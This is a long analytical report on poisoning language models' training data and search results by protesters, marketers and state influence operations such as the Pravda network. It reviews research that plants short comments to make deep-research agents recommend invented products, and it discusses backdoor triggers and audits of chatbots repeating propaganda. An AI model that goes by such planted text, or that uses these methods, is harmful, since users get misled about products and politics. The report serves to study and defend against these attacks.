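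These experiments used random strings and shuffled words, which a model can easily learn to distinguish from real writing. Fluent text containing a false fact might do more damage per token, because it has no obvious sign that the model should treat it differently. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues did not train any models on the tools' output, so its effect is unmeasured. But unless fluent errors are many thousands of times as harmful as noise, the quantities so far are too small to matter.

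Publicity makes a developer's task easier, because a company can block Poison Fountain's address and download as much of its output as it likes to train a detector. Several commenters on Hacker News expected this and wondered why anyone would bother with the project. But the service writes something new for every request, so a developer can't just delete copies of known documents. Asking a language model to spot the errors may not work well either. When the researchers gave six models the instructions their human judges had used, the models' agreement with the humans ranged from 0.16 to 0.57, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The humans' agreement with one another was 0.92.

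The filters are weakest against corrupted code. A public procedure for cleaning code kept 93.6% of Poison Fountain's code, almost as much as the 95.0% it kept of ordinary code from the code-sharing site GitHub. However, that procedure takes its code from repositories rather than web pages, so someone would first have to upload the corrupted code to a repository. Checking who uploaded the code, and when, may be more useful than checking whether it looks like code.

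The campaigners' main strength is that they have many volunteers, who don't need to make a profit. If all 46,000 followers of PoisonAI set out to supply 5.9 billion tokens, or 0.1% of Olmo 3's training text, each would need to get about 128,000 tokens into the corpus, roughly the length of a novel. If only one page in eighty got in, each would have to publish the equivalent of eighty novels. Language models could write them, but the volunteers would still need sites that crawlers visit often, and their text would probably make the model slightly worse rather than ruin it.

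Protesters and pranksters might do better by agreeing on a single phrase and making models fail whenever it appears, which might take only 250 documents. But if they recruit in public, developers will learn the phrase and can search the corpus for it. They can't recruit thousands of strangers while keeping the phrase secret, so secrecy would make them much more like the criminals and intelligence services discussed later.

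### The moral case and the people in the way

Some academics defend poisoning as protest. *Stuff's In the face of rampant AI, is data poisoning a new form* (2026), an article by three researchers at Monash University, compares it to hotel workers putting salt in the sugar bowls during a labour dispute. They argue that if AI companies violate people's rights to privacy, copyright or safe work with the state's approval, poisoning may be justified civil disobedience. They quote the philosopher John Rawls, who called civil disobedience "one of the stabilising devices of a constitutional system". They also warn that poisoning may break computer-misuse laws in the US or the UK. Thomson, a researcher in visual communication, similarly suggests treating poisoning as a response to an intrusion on artists' moral rights.

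Rawls's defence of civil disobedience fits Poison Fountain poorly. He had in mind people who break the law openly and accept the penalty, partly to show that they respect the law in general, whereas the project's spokesperson is anonymous. An artist who alters her own pictures before posting them is much easier to defend, and may not be breaking any law.

The main objection to poisoning as protest is that it hurts the wrong people. The Monash researchers accept that users trust AI systems too much, so a poisoned model could add to the harms that the protesters want to prevent. A programmer who has never scraped anyone's work may copy a faulty function from such a model into a hospital's software. In *AI poisoning*, Wilkowski (2026) doubts that such methods count as resistance to the exploitation of creative work.

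One Hacker News commenter replied that people should stop trusting chatbots, the sooner the better. This argument works reasonably well for PoisonAI, since anyone who reads that the president has died of rabies can check the news and will be more careful next time. It works badly for Poison Fountain because its errors are easy to miss, and errors that users never notice can hurt them without making them less trusting.

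Smaller developers may also suffer more than the companies the protesters have in mind. Large companies can pay staff to clean their data, while a university group is more likely to download a public corpus and rely on its existing filters. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues found only one page of trap text in a finished corpus, and it was in FineWeb, which anyone can use for free. Some commenters on Hacker News worried that poisoning the web now would protect the companies that had already scraped it, because new competitors would have to start from dirtier data.

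## Spammers and marketers who want to be recommended

Unlike protesters, who can be satisfied by an attack that changes nothing, marketers need theirs to sell a product. They have spent over twenty years writing text to make search engines rank their pages higher, so the history of search spam is a good guide to how they will treat language models.

### How search spam works

Spammers exploit the rules that search engines use to rank pages. *Web Spam Taxonomy*, by Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina, defines spamming as any deliberate action meant to make a page look more relevant or important than its "true value" justifies. When the paper appeared in the mid-2000s, search engines judged relevance mainly by the words on a page and importance mainly by the links pointing to it, and spammers faked both.

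A simple measure of relevance multiplies the share of a page's words that match the query by the rarity of the matching word across all pages. If "apple" makes up 6 of the 30 words on a page, and 4 of the 40 pages in a collection contain it, the page scores

6/30 × 40/4 = 2.

A spammer can't make the word rarer but can repeat it. Adding "apple" another 30 times raises the score to 36/60 × 10 = 6 without making the page more useful. Other spammers filled pages with unrelated words, sometimes whole dictionaries, to match as many queries as possible. This worked best for rare words, because few legitimate pages competed for them. Planted pages have the same advantage in data voids today.

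Spammers made their pages look important by leaving links in blog comments and wikis, buying expired domains that other sites still linked to, and building networks of sites that linked to one another. They also hid the spam from human visitors, for example by sending them a different page from the one they sent crawlers.

Large networks of linked sites were once too expensive for most spammers, but within a few years cheap domains and hosting had made them common. Spammers also put so many false keywords into the description fields of their pages that some search engines began to ignore those fields. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina estimated from the few surveys available that 10–15% of the web's content was spam.

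They accepted that some search consultants help everyone by making pages clearer and better organised. They considered the work spam when it improved a page's ranking without improving the page.

### What spam earns

The best measurements of what spam earns come from email. For *Spamalytics* (2008), Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues infiltrated Storm, a network of hijacked computers that sent spam. They changed the links in some of its emails to lead to a harmless copy of the advertised pharmacy, then counted how many people tried to buy something.

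| Stage | Number | Share of addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Addresses that Storm targeted | 347.6 million | 100% |
| Emails that reached a mail server (estimate) | 82.7 million | 23.8% |
| Visits to the pharmacy | 10,522 | 0.003% |
| Visits to its purchase page | 28 | 0.000008% |

Those 28 purchases would have brought in about $2,732, or roughly $8 for every million emails. Services that sent spam for other people charged around $80 per million, so a pharmacy that hired one would have lost most of what it paid. Kanich and colleagues suspected that Storm's operators were selling the drugs themselves. If so, the whole network might have brought in about $3.5 million a year, though an estimate based on 28 purchases is very uncertain.

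Spam can be profitable even when almost everyone ignores it, as long as each message costs next to nothing to send. But the profit may be so small that a modest rise in costs would wipe it out.

In *Click Trajectories*, Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues looked for the spammers' costs that would be easiest to raise. They collected nearly a billion links from spam sent between August and October 2010, followed them to the shops, and placed more than 100 orders. Most of what the spammers needed was cheap to replace. A new domain could cost less than a dollar, and thousands of companies were willing to host a website. Bank accounts were harder to replace. Three banks handled the money for over 95% of the spam-advertised goods in the study, and opening an account at a new bank took days or weeks. The team kept placing orders for another four months and found that many sellers had switched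 banks, but only one bank was new to the study.

Virus Bulletin, a security publication, called the research behind this figure valuable in *95% of spam monetized through three banks* (2011), but doubted that closing three banks would end spam. Spammers had recovered from major setbacks before, and much of their spam did not sell goods directly.

Levchenko and colleagues point out that the same business model lies behind blog spam and the manipulation of search results. Search manipulation can be fairly concentrated too. *Search + Seizure* (Wang, Der and colleagues, 2014) tracked counterfeit luxury goods in search results for sixteen brands over eight months and traced the activity it identified to 52 campaigns.

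If marketers treat chatbots the way spammers treated email and search, they will publish large amounts of cheap text, rewrite it whenever the rules change, and stop when it is no longer profitable. Email spammers, for example, moved to networks of hijacked computers when mail servers began blocking known senders, and made every message different when filters began to recognise their wording.

It is easier to show that people arrive when the return rises than that they leave when it falls, since spammers who abandon one method may just take up another. *Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018) reports that when the price of bitcoin passed $10,000 in 2017, crowds of people tried to get free or stolen time on Google's cloud computers to mine it. Mining there would normally lose money, but thousands watched YouTube tutorials on how to do it.

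### The attempts to poison Gmail's spam filter

Spammers have also tried to poison Gmail's spam filter, which learns partly from users' reports that a message is or isn't spam. Bursztein, who worked on fighting abuse at Google, reported that some of the most advanced spam groups had tried to mislead the filter by marking huge numbers of spam emails as legitimate. There were at least four large attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018. Bursztein gives no figures for how far, if at all, they shifted the filter.

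The Gmail case is data poisoning for profit, and an exception to the general finding that real attackers ignore the methods researchers study. But the filter was an unusually attractive target because it stood directly between spammers and their customers, and it learned from reports that anyone with an account could send. Spammers could presumably check the results by emailing a Gmail account of their own. The case shows that spammers will corrupt training data when the reward is quick and visible, but it is weak evidence that they would do so in pretraining, where the reward is slow and uncertain.

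Bursztein recommends preventing any small group of users or internet addresses from supplying a large share of the training data. Google could do this because it knew which account had sent each report. But a developer who trains on web text often can't tell whether a hundred comments came from a hundred people or from one. Bursztein also recommends comparing each new version of a filter with the previous one and testing it on a fixed set of known examples before release.

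### Writing for chatbots

Generative engine optimisation means writing or placing web content so that AI systems will cite or recommend it. Aggarwal and colleagues set it out as a research problem in a 2024 paper. According to *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, 2026), that paper showed that authoritative language, quotations, citations and statistics can affect whether a source appears in an AI system's answer. Early work mostly started from a fixed set of pages that a search had already found. Marketers also have to get their pages found, which is harder and supports a search-optimisation industry worth more than $80 billion a year.

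One shortcut is to post on a site that chatbots already use. Bloomberg's *Reddit Is Cracking Down on AI Marketing Slop With Its Own AI* (2026) describes Reddit as one of the sources that chatbots cite most, because people consider it a place for honest opinions. OpenAI and Alphabet, Google's parent company, have content deals with Reddit that let their AI tools draw on its forums.

Some companies sell peptides, which are short chains of amino acids, on a grey market to people who want to get fitter or live longer. In late May 2026, the moderators of the forum r/biohackers announced a ban on new posts about peptides and hormone replacement therapy. Koebler (2026), in *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search*, reports that the moderators accused companies of secretly posting there so that chatbots would pick up their claims.

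The moderators also blamed a surge of interest in peptides and many AI-written posts, so it is unclear how much of the problem came from sellers. The ban works against all three causes, but it also stops honest users from warning one another about a bad product.

Reddit has responded with its own AI tools, which have cut users' exposure to spam by 20% and remove nearly 2 million fake votes a day, according to MediaPost's *Reddit Infiltrated By AI Stealth Marketing In Brand Citation Race* (2026). *Как обмануть ChatGPT короткой фразой c Reddit* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news report, mentions that Reddit may also ask the owners of suspicious accounts to confirm that they are human.

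Removing fake votes probably helps, because votes determine which comments appear near the top of a thread, where an AI system is more likely to read them. But a 20% cut in the spam users see still leaves most of it, and someone a company pays to pose as a happy customer can easily prove that they are human.

### What thirteen words can do

Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov of Cornell Tech tested how much a short comment can change an AI system's answers. They used three open "deep-research" systems, which run many web searches for each question and then write a report with citations. They asked these systems 176 questions in 11 groups, on subjects such as restaurants, antivirus software and how to cancel a cable contract. Pages from sites where anyone can post made up 17–23% of what the systems retrieved, and some of these pages came up repeatedly for different questions on the same subject.

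The researchers intercepted each system's search results, rather than posting anything online, and added about 13 words in favour of an invented product or business to the entry for one page. For each subject, they chose the page that the system had retrieved most often among those open to public contributions.

| Share of runs | Co-STORM | STORM | OmniThink |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted words reached the system | 60.6% | 76.2% | 57.4% |
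| Report named the invented product | 30.7% | 37.1% | 21.7% |
| Report named it, counting only runs that the words reached | 50.6% | 48.6% | 37.8% |

The 38–51% success rate in the paper's summary is the last row of the table. Across all runs, the systems named the product 22–37% of the time, which is still a lot for 13 words. The researchers also added a longer passage to the ends of full Reddit threads. The passage made up less than 4% of the text the systems read, but 18–31% of the reports named the product.

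Recommendations were much easier to manipulate on some subjects than on others. When the planted words reached a system, it recommended an invented roadside-assistance service in 45–100% of its reports, but an invented cryptocurrency in at most 30%. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov suggest that language models may be more sceptical of an unknown cryptocurrency. For weight-loss supplements, the planted words never reached any system, probably because the searches mostly returned other sources, such as health authorities.

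After moderators of supplement forums reported real attacks, the team ran another simulation with 460 questions adapted from such forums. One system recommended a nonexistent compound in 46 of its reports (10%). Somebody who followed that advice would presumably buy from whoever had invented the name.

These results may overstate the danger to people who use the best chatbots. All three systems wrote their reports with GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, and a stronger model might be harder to fool. The researchers chose their target pages from records of each system's own searches, which a marketer wouldn't have. They also didn't test how long such comments would stay up before moderators removed them. But they always put the planted words last, where a system is least likely to read them, and this may understate the danger.

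The researchers could not run the attack on commercial systems without publishing false claims on the real web, so they looked at which pages those systems cited instead. User-written pages made up 12.1% of the citations from Google's Gemini Deep Research but only 0.4% from OpenAI's equivalent. A planted Reddit comment would therefore probably have a much better chance of influencing Google's system, unless OpenAI's reads such pages without citing them.

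Ignoring every page that the public can edit would block this attack. When the researchers tried this on Co-STORM, an automated grader's average score for the reports fell only from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5. They warn that such scores mostly reflect how well the model writes, so the scores may not reflect the loss of first-hand experience. Someone asking how to cancel a cable contract, for example, may learn more from other customers' complaints than from the cable company.

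### Whether marketing text reaches the weights

The Cornell experiments relied entirely on retrieval, and marketers have good reason to prefer it. The peptide sellers appear to be doing what the boot marketer in the earlier example would do.

Text written for retrieval stays online unless somebody removes it, so it can also end up in a pretraining corpus. Reddit blocks simple automated requests for its pages, which may keep some recent comments out of public archives. But companies with content deals don't need those archives, and developers also reuse older collections of Reddit text. Marketers can also publish on their own websites and let in every crawler.

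How much of this text survives filtering probably depends on its style. Old-fashioned search spam, with its repetition and copied pages, should do badly in a pipeline like Olmo 3's. A well-written article on the best hiking boots should do much better, because the quality filter favours clear answers to questions, and marketers who write for chatbots are trying to produce those.

The Cornell team found some evidence that such text is hard to filter out. They compared 300 search snippets containing planted text with 300 ordinary ones of the same length, using three standard measures of how predictable a text is to a language model. The planted snippets were slightly more predictable, so a filter that removed the least predictable text would tend to remove real people's comments and keep the advertising. None of the measures separated the two groups well, with scores between 0.62 and 0.68 on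 a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The snippets were short, and a filter applied to whole pages might work better.

Getting into the corpus is still a long way from changing the model. Suppose a company posts 5,000 comments of about 50 tokens each. At the survival rate that Graf and colleagues measured for pages with comments, about 4%, the corpus would gain

5,000 × 0.04 × 50 = 10,000 tokens.

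In an experiment on brand preferences, influencing even a small model took about fifty times as much text as one of the company's campaigns would plant, and later training removed most of the effect. The company would have to repeat its campaign every month for more than four years to plant that much text.

A marketer wants the model to mention the brand when someone asks for good hiking boots, and the corpus already contains a huge amount of text about those. An invented brand name has no competition in the corpus, but that makes the marketer's job easier only if customers already know the name and ask about it.

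Marketers as a group publish far more than any single company, but they mostly work against one another. If ten boot companies each plant the claim that their boots are the best, a model is unlikely to favour any of them. Their efforts would add up only where competitors make the same claim. Every peptide seller gains when people believe peptides are safe and effective, whichever brand they buy. A hundred rival campaigns could bias a model in favour of peptides in general, even though none of the sellers was trying to change its weights. The experiments on brand preferences set one company against another, so they don't test this. Researchers could test it by planting praise for many competing brands of one product and asking the model whether the product works.

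Marketers are unlikely to pay for an attack on pretraining, but they may well be the largest source of planted text in most corpora. If AI companies made it harder to influence retrieval, marketers would write less of this text, so less would end up in training data.

### Promotion, disguise and sabotage

Not all of this is poisoning. A company that openly publishes accurate information about its boots passes Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina's test, because its page has become more useful as well as more visible.

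A seller who poses as a customer is much more harmful than one who promotes a product openly. People usually discount what a company says about its own product, but they can't do so when they don't know the company is speaking. A chatbot can add to the harm by repeating the claim as the experience of ordinary users. Posing as a customer is also illegal in many countries, so regulators can act against it.

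Pressure on payments might work against some of these sellers. A company that sells unapproved drugs needs a bank willing to take the risk, and there may not be many. It wouldn't work against an ordinary boot company that pays for fake reviews, since any bank would be glad to have its business.

Marketers can also attack a competitor. Bursztein shows a post from a black-market forum about how to "use Google" to take out a rival, and warns that people will turn any feedback system against legitimate users. A company might plant false stories about a rival's product in training data. It would take all the risk of being sued but share the benefit with the rival's other competitors, so this attack makes most sense in a market that two companies dominate.

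Punishing companies for planted text is complicated because a competitor may have planted it as sabotage. Bursztein has seen many cases of attackers giving fake likes to innocent people's content, either to cover their own tracks or to get those people penalised. If an AI company refused to recommend any brand found in planted comments, a competitor could get a brand banned by posting a few hundred clumsy advertisements for it. A developer can safely discard planted text without knowing who paid for it, but needs to find out before penalising the brand.

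## Covert influence operations

A covert influence operation is an organised attempt to change political opinion while hiding who is behind it. The people who run one have no simple way to tell whether it is working, so they can continue for years without persuading anyone, whereas a marketer who plants text can count the sales and stop if there are none. The Pravda network, the operation researchers most often accuse of targeting language models, has published millions of articles that hardly anybody reads.

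### The Pravda network

Pravda is a group of pro-Kremlin websites that publish no original reporting. They use software to copy and translate posts from Telegram channels and Russian state media, such as the news agencies TASS and RIA Novosti. The Finnish company CheckFirst monitors the network. Its *Introducing our new Pravda network dataset* (2026) counts 15,046,455 articles on 88 websites in 47 languages between June 2023 and 28 October 2026. The English-language hub is the largest, with 2.4 million articles.

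VIGINUM, the French government agency that counters foreign information operations, exposed the network in February 2024 and linked it to TigerWeb, an IT company in occupied Crimea. The EU imposed sanctions on TigerWeb and its founder in July 2025. Neither step had much visible effect. By CheckFirst's figures, the network published about 18,600 articles a day in 2025 and 17,300 a day in the first ten months of 2026.

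Much of the coverage says the network published 3.6 million articles in 2024. That figure seems to come from American Sunlight Project's *A Pro-Russia Content Network Foreshadows the Automated Future of Info Ops* (2025). Researchers at this US nonprofit counted what ten of the sites published over 48 hours in early 2025, then scaled the result up to the whole network and a full year. The figure is therefore an estimate of the yearly rate in early 2025, not the number published in 2024. Once likely duplicates are removed, CheckFirst's totals leave only about 3 million articles for 2023 and 2024 combined. The estimate was much too low for 2025, as the researchers had expected, because their sample missed some of the busiest sites.

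Few people visit the network's sites. The one aimed at the United States received 955 visits in December 2024, lasting 29 seconds on average. It published 3,474 articles in two days the following month. The network's sites linked to 67 Telegram channels, half of which had eight subscribers or fewer.

### The argument that Pravda targets AI models

The American Sunlight Project coined the term LLM grooming. Its argument that Pravda is doing this runs roughly as follows:

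1. The network publishes an enormous amount and copies the same articles across dozens of sites.
2. The sites are unpleasant for people to use, and nobody seems to be trying to attract more readers.
3. The network does try to attract software, for example through search engine optimisation.
4. Its main intended audience is therefore software.
5. That software includes the crawlers that collect text for language models, so the network may exist to influence those models.

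There is fairly good evidence that the sites aren't meant for human readers. They have no search box, their pictures overlap, and their home pages often fail to scroll. Chinese articles refer to the BRICS countries as "BRIKS", a spelling carried over from Russian. The American Sunlight Project contrasts the sites with RT, the Russian state broadcaster, which has a well-designed site and has put considerable resources into reaching Americans.

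The evidence that the network targets language models in particular is much weaker than the evidence that it targets software in general. Search engines also use crawlers, and the same optimisation helps a page rank in ordinary search results. The timing is also inconclusive. The American Sunlight Project notes that the network appeared in February 2023, a few months after ChatGPT, but a footnote in its report dates the network's founding to early 2022, before ChatGPT existed.

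Copying is also a poor way to get into training data if developers remove duplicates, as the Olmo team does. The American Sunlight Project acknowledges that outsiders don't know which other developers do so. Removing duplicates would not remove translations, because each is a different text, but developers who keep only English text would discard most of them.

At least three other explanations fit the same facts. The network may be trying to fill ordinary search results so that people see the same claim repeatedly and start to believe it.

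The Pravda network may also be laundering links. An editor who would reject a link to RT might accept the same story from an unfamiliar site. *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025), a joint investigation by CheckFirst and the Digital Forensic Research Lab at the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, found that Wikipedia editors and X users were citing Pravda sites. By CheckFirst's count, 44 language editions of Wikipedia contained more than 1,900 links to these sites. Another 153 links or references appeared in Community Notes, the corrections that users of X attach to posts.

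The third possibility is that the network's operators are mainly trying to impress their funders. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* points out that Kremlin campaigns often exaggerate their influence to justify their budgets. Fifteen million articles in 47 languages would help the operators do that, and Western headlines about infected chatbots would help even more. This would explain why nobody fixes the scrolling, but it is a guess about TigerWeb based on how other campaigns behave.

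These motives can coexist, and the public evidence largely leaves open which of them drive the network. The motive affects what a defence can achieve. If the network exists to launder links or win contracts, developers who keep its articles out of their models will protect their users but won't persuade its operators to stop.

The evidence of intent is better for another Russian contractor, the Social Design Agency, which is under US, UK and EU sanctions. *Russia's wiki warfare tries to distort reality, documents show* (Baker and Bengani, 2026) describes leaked plans for a "Project 2026", a network of Wikipedia-style sites, media outlets and fake think tanks meant to shape how people and chatbots understand politics. According to ZN.ua's *Фейкові ЗМІ і клони Вікіпедії*, a Ukrainian summary of the leak, one document dated less than two months before Armenia's parliamentary election proposed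 a copy of Wikipedia for the country, with pro-Russian material in its most popular articles. Bloomberg found three such sites, which their hosting company later blocked. The documents show that the agency wanted to reach language models, or at least thought a client would pay for it, but they don't show that the plan worked.

### What chatbots repeat when they search the web

The claim that Pravda had succeeded came mainly from the NewsGuard report with the 33% figure, *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025). Sadeghi and Blachez asked ten chatbots about 15 false stories the network had spread. According to Gizmodo, the chatbots debunked the stories in 48% of answers and gave no real answer in 18%, and seven of the ten cited Pravda articles.

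Gizmodo also described the network's articles as "now incorporated into the 10 largest AI models", which the audit could not show. NewsGuard itself said, as quoted by Meduza (2025), that Pravda was infiltrating the "retrieved data" of chatbots.

Seven months later, Alyukov and colleagues published a much lower figure, 5%. They had tested ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Copilot and Grok-2 in April 2025 with three types of question. The table shows which types led the chatbots to cite Pravda.

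| Type of question | Example | Answers | Answers citing Pravda |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad claims that major outlets had debunked | Do NATO forces fight in Ukraine? | 96 | 0 |
| Questions taken from NewsGuard's report | Did Zelensky ban Truth Social? | 160 | 14 |
| Narrow claims found only in pro-Kremlin sources | Were NATO generals killed in Sumy by a Russian Iskander missile? | 160 | 20 |

Only four of the 34 answers that cited Pravda used it to support a false claim. The others mostly warned that the claim was unverified or tied it to disinformation, though about a third presented Pravda as one side of "conflicting reports". Almost all the citations came from Copilot. Gemini was the most likely to support a false claim, at 13.5%.

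Several differences probably contribute to the gap between 33% and 5%. NewsGuard tested more chatbots, and only with false stories that Pravda had spread, whereas some of Alyukov's questions were about claims that every major newspaper had covered. Alyukov and colleagues also accuse NewsGuard of using obscure prompts designed to evade safety filters, and of counting answers that repeated a claim but flagged it as disinformation. NewsGuard didn't publish its full set of prompts, so outsiders can't check how much each difference matters. The 5% figure is also uncertain, because it comes from 13 questions asked many times, and a different 13 might have given a very different result.

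Alyukov and colleagues conclude that data voids explain the citations better than grooming does. If grooming had worked, they argue, chatbots would cite Pravda on all kinds of questions, but they did so only where better sources were missing. This is a good argument that Pravda has not distorted chatbots in general, but a weaker one against manipulation, because filling a data void is one way to manipulate a search. Someone who wanted chatbots to repeat a false story would expect to succeed mainly where nobody else had written about it. Alyukov and colleagues reply that a network trying to exploit data voids would concentrate on obscure subjects, while Pravda copies everything. That seems right about Pravda, but other operations are more selective.

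*Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), by the British nonprofit Global Disinformation Index, looked only at data voids, using claims that Kremlin-aligned sites promoted and mainstream outlets had barely mentioned. Researchers asked Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large about these claims and collected 128 answers from each. Claude repeated the claim in 70% of its answers and Mistral in 71%.

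Those figures include answers that attributed the claim to Russia or cast doubt on it. Claude presented the claim as true in 28% of the answers that repeated one, or about 20% of all its answers. For Mistral, the shares were 48% and about 34%. One question was whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, which it had not. Mistral was asked eight times, and sometimes found no evidence for the claim and sometimes stated it as fact. Claude attributed it to Russia's defence ministry and said it could find no independent confirmation.

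The 70% figure is compatible with Alyukov's 5%, because one study asked only about data voids and the other mixed them with familiar subjects. Neither study measured how often ordinary users ask about data voids. AI companies could find out from their records, and Alyukov and colleagues suggest that the companies publish aggregated data.

### Russian answers and open state media

The largest audit, *LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026), suggests that the focus on Pravda is misplaced. The study, from a NATO-accredited research centre in Riga, analysed 18,263 answers about Latvia's 2026 parliamentary election from Claude, Gemini, OpenAI Search and Google AI Overviews, and recorded how often each answer cited sources that hostile states own or influence.

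| Language of the answer | Answers citing a hostile-state source |
|---|---|
| Russian | 34.6% |
| English | 9.8% |
| Latvian | 4.0% |

Pravda accounted for only 1% of the hostile citations. Most of the others were to Russian state media and institutions that publish under their own names. The rate did not rise as the election approached, so the researchers attribute the pattern mainly to how the assistants choose sources rather than to a coordinated campaign. In a comparison with Sweden's 2026 election, 20.9% of Russian-language answers cited such sources.

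The assistants cited hostile-state sources most often on well-documented topics, so data voids can't explain many of those citations. A likelier explanation is that a question in Russian leads to a search of Russian-language pages, where outlets like TASS are prominent. If so, a voter in Riga who asks in Russian will get more Russian state sources than one who asks in Latvian, even if the Pravda network shuts down.

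An answer can cite state media and still be accurate. The researchers found the answers generally factual, and TASS can report the date of an election correctly. But the assistants rarely told users that a source was state-owned, which matters more for questions about the war than for questions about polling stations.

The share of state sources also depends on the subject. When ISD, a research group that studies extremism and disinformation, asked four chatbots about the war in Ukraine in English, Spanish, French, German and Italian, almost a fifth of the answers cited sources that ISD attributed to the Russian state. Questions biased towards Russia led to more of these citations. A chatbot's use of state sources can also change within months. Marchl, Chomnalez and Blachez (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI Chatbot Is Leaning More on Russian and Iranian Propaganda Sources*, found that Claude repeated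 pro-Kremlin falsehoods in 15% of answers to typical users' questions, citing Russian state-affiliated media every time. In seven earlier audits, it had cited such media in only 4%.

Covert operations seem to do better when they invent a story than when they copy one. A new fabrication creates its own data void, because no reliable outlet has yet written about the invented event. InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026) reports that Demos, a British think tank, studied 3,000 answers from five models about claims made by the Foundation to Battle Injustice. The foundation presents itself as a human rights group, but the late Russian mercenary leader Yevgeny Prigozhin founded it and the EU has sanctioned it. About one answer in six supported or amplified the foundation's claims, and another 31% used them without naming their source.

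In October 2026, the day after early voting began, a video falsely accused James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Texas, of misconduct. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* links the video to Russia and reports that Google's and Microsoft's AI tools repeated falsehoods from it. The article appeared on 2 November, less than two weeks after the video, so the falsehoods can only have reached users through retrieval. An operation trying to influence an election has little reason to corrupt training data and wait for the next model to learn from it.

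### What is in the training data

Testing a model without web search comes closer to showing whether propaganda has changed its weights. The Decoder's *How easily can Russian propaganda fool AI models?* describes a benchmark from the Institute of the Estonian Language, which put 75 questions in three languages to 60 models. *These LLMs are the best at resisting Russian propaganda* (2026) reports that the models had to answer without searching. Claude models ranked highest, and Mistral's ranked in the bottom third.

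A Claude model also graded the answers, which might have favoured other Claude models, although disinformation experts checked the grading. The ranking fits the Global Disinformation Index's finding that Mistral was more likely to present retrieved claims as true, so a model's training may affect how readily it accepts retrieved claims. But the benchmark doesn't show whether a poor score comes from planted text, ordinary Russian news or weak post-training.

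DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline*, published in April 2026, searched Common Crawl for the propaganda itself. The archive held 37 pages from Pravda's English-language site in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. The site has a sitemap that makes its pages easy for crawlers to find, and DFRLab suspects that Common Crawl had also begun to rate the domain as more valuable.

DFRLab then tested whether Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large Meta model with no post-training, had memorised propaganda from several sources. The researchers gave the model the opening of a known article and checked whether it produced the rest.

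| Material | What Common Crawl held | What the model reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| English Pravda articles | About 40,000 pages by November 2025 | Too recent to test |
| An RT article on supposed US biological laboratories in Ukraine | At least 17 captures in 2023 | Almost the whole text |
| Doppelgänger's "Reliable Russian News" site | Nearly 10,000 pages from 2023 | Nothing |
| Glassbridge news pages | Pages with no article text | Nothing |
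| A press release on a Glassbridge site | The full text | Almost the whole text |

Doppelgänger is a long-running Russian operation. Its failure here shows that a model may memorise none of an operation's pages even when thousands of them are archived. Meta's filters may have removed the pages, or the pages may have stayed in the training data and influenced the model slightly, since a model can learn from text it can't recite.

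Glassbridge is a group of Chinese public-relations firms that republish Chinese state media under other names. Its pages use scripts to load their articles, and Common Crawl doesn't run scripts, so the archive contains the page layouts without the articles. Pages that didn't need scripts would have reached more training corpora. The firms' press releases don't need them, and the model could reproduce one about a documentary from CGTN, a Chinese state broadcaster, but the same release also went out through a commercial newswire, so the model may well have learned it elsewhere.

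The RT result has a similar weakness. Other sites often copy RT, and the test can't show which copy the model learned from. The result also shows only that the model memorised the text. A model that can complete an RT article from its first sentence may still say, when asked, that the laboratories were not making weapons.

The model was too old for a proper test of Pravda, because its training data ended in December 2023 and most of the network's articles appeared later. Olmo 3 would be little better, because its web text stops in December 2024, and the archive held 37 English Pravda pages a month earlier. A proper test needs a large base model trained on text from 2025 or later, and companies rarely release such models before post-training.

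DFRLab nevertheless predicts that this material "will almost certainly skew future LLM responses" on subjects that matter to Russian foreign policy. It cites the finding about 250 documents, but that finding concerned backdoors, which need a trigger, and Pravda's articles contain none.

The amounts found so far look small for a large English corpus. Suppose that an average Pravda article contains 400 tokens, which is a guess. If one page in eighty gets into the final dataset, the 40,000 pages would supply

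40,000 / 80 × 400 = 200,000 tokens.

If all of these pages got into the training data, they would supply 16 million tokens. Graf and colleagues shifted a model's preferences with a poison rate as low as 0.001%. In a training run the size of Olmo 3's, that rate would be 59 million tokens, or about 150,000 articles. The English hub has already published sixteen times that many. The network has been limited so far because Common Crawl collected only a small part of its output, but the amount collected grew a thousandfold in a year. Private crawlers may have taken more.

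If the number of planted tokens matters more than their share of the training data, Pravda might already have enough to shift a base model slightly on one subject. But its articles are spread across thousands of subjects, and in Graf's experiments later training removed most of the shift.

### Campaigns that a government openly pays for

A government can also hire a company to do this work under its own name. In the United States, firms that try to influence the public for a foreign government have to register with the Justice Department under the Foreign Agents Registration Act and file their contracts.

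404 Media used such filings to report that Israel was funding a "synthetic think tank" to influence AI search results. The filings include an invoice dated 30 April 2026 for $900,000 to develop the project, and another showing that Havas Media, an advertising agency working for Israel, paid a contractor called Piro $100,000 for two months' work. The first invoice covers researching audiences, writing scripts, producing material and distributing it on "digital and social media platforms in the United States". This could also describe an ordinary publicity campaign, so the invoice alone doesn't show that chatbots were the target.

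Campaigns like this are only partly covert, because anyone can look up the sponsor in a government register. But a person who reads a chatbot's answer won't know to look. The campaigns count as attacks under the definition used here only if the pages themselves don't name the government that paid for them. If the pages do name it, a developer can decide how much to trust them, as with any other official source.

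Most marketers could not justify spending this much, and the money would be spread over far fewer pages than Pravda publishes. Professional writers can produce original, well-organised articles that survive quality filters and duplicate removal, so a million dollars might get more text into a corpus than Pravda's copying does. No one has publicly measured what the Israeli-funded material achieved in retrieval or training.

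### Where the threat is greatest

In English, covert networks have little chance of changing what models say about subjects that major outlets cover well. They have a better chance with subjects that get little coverage, such as a village few journalists visit or a newly invented scandal. The danger there is that a model will retrieve the network's pages when it answers a question.

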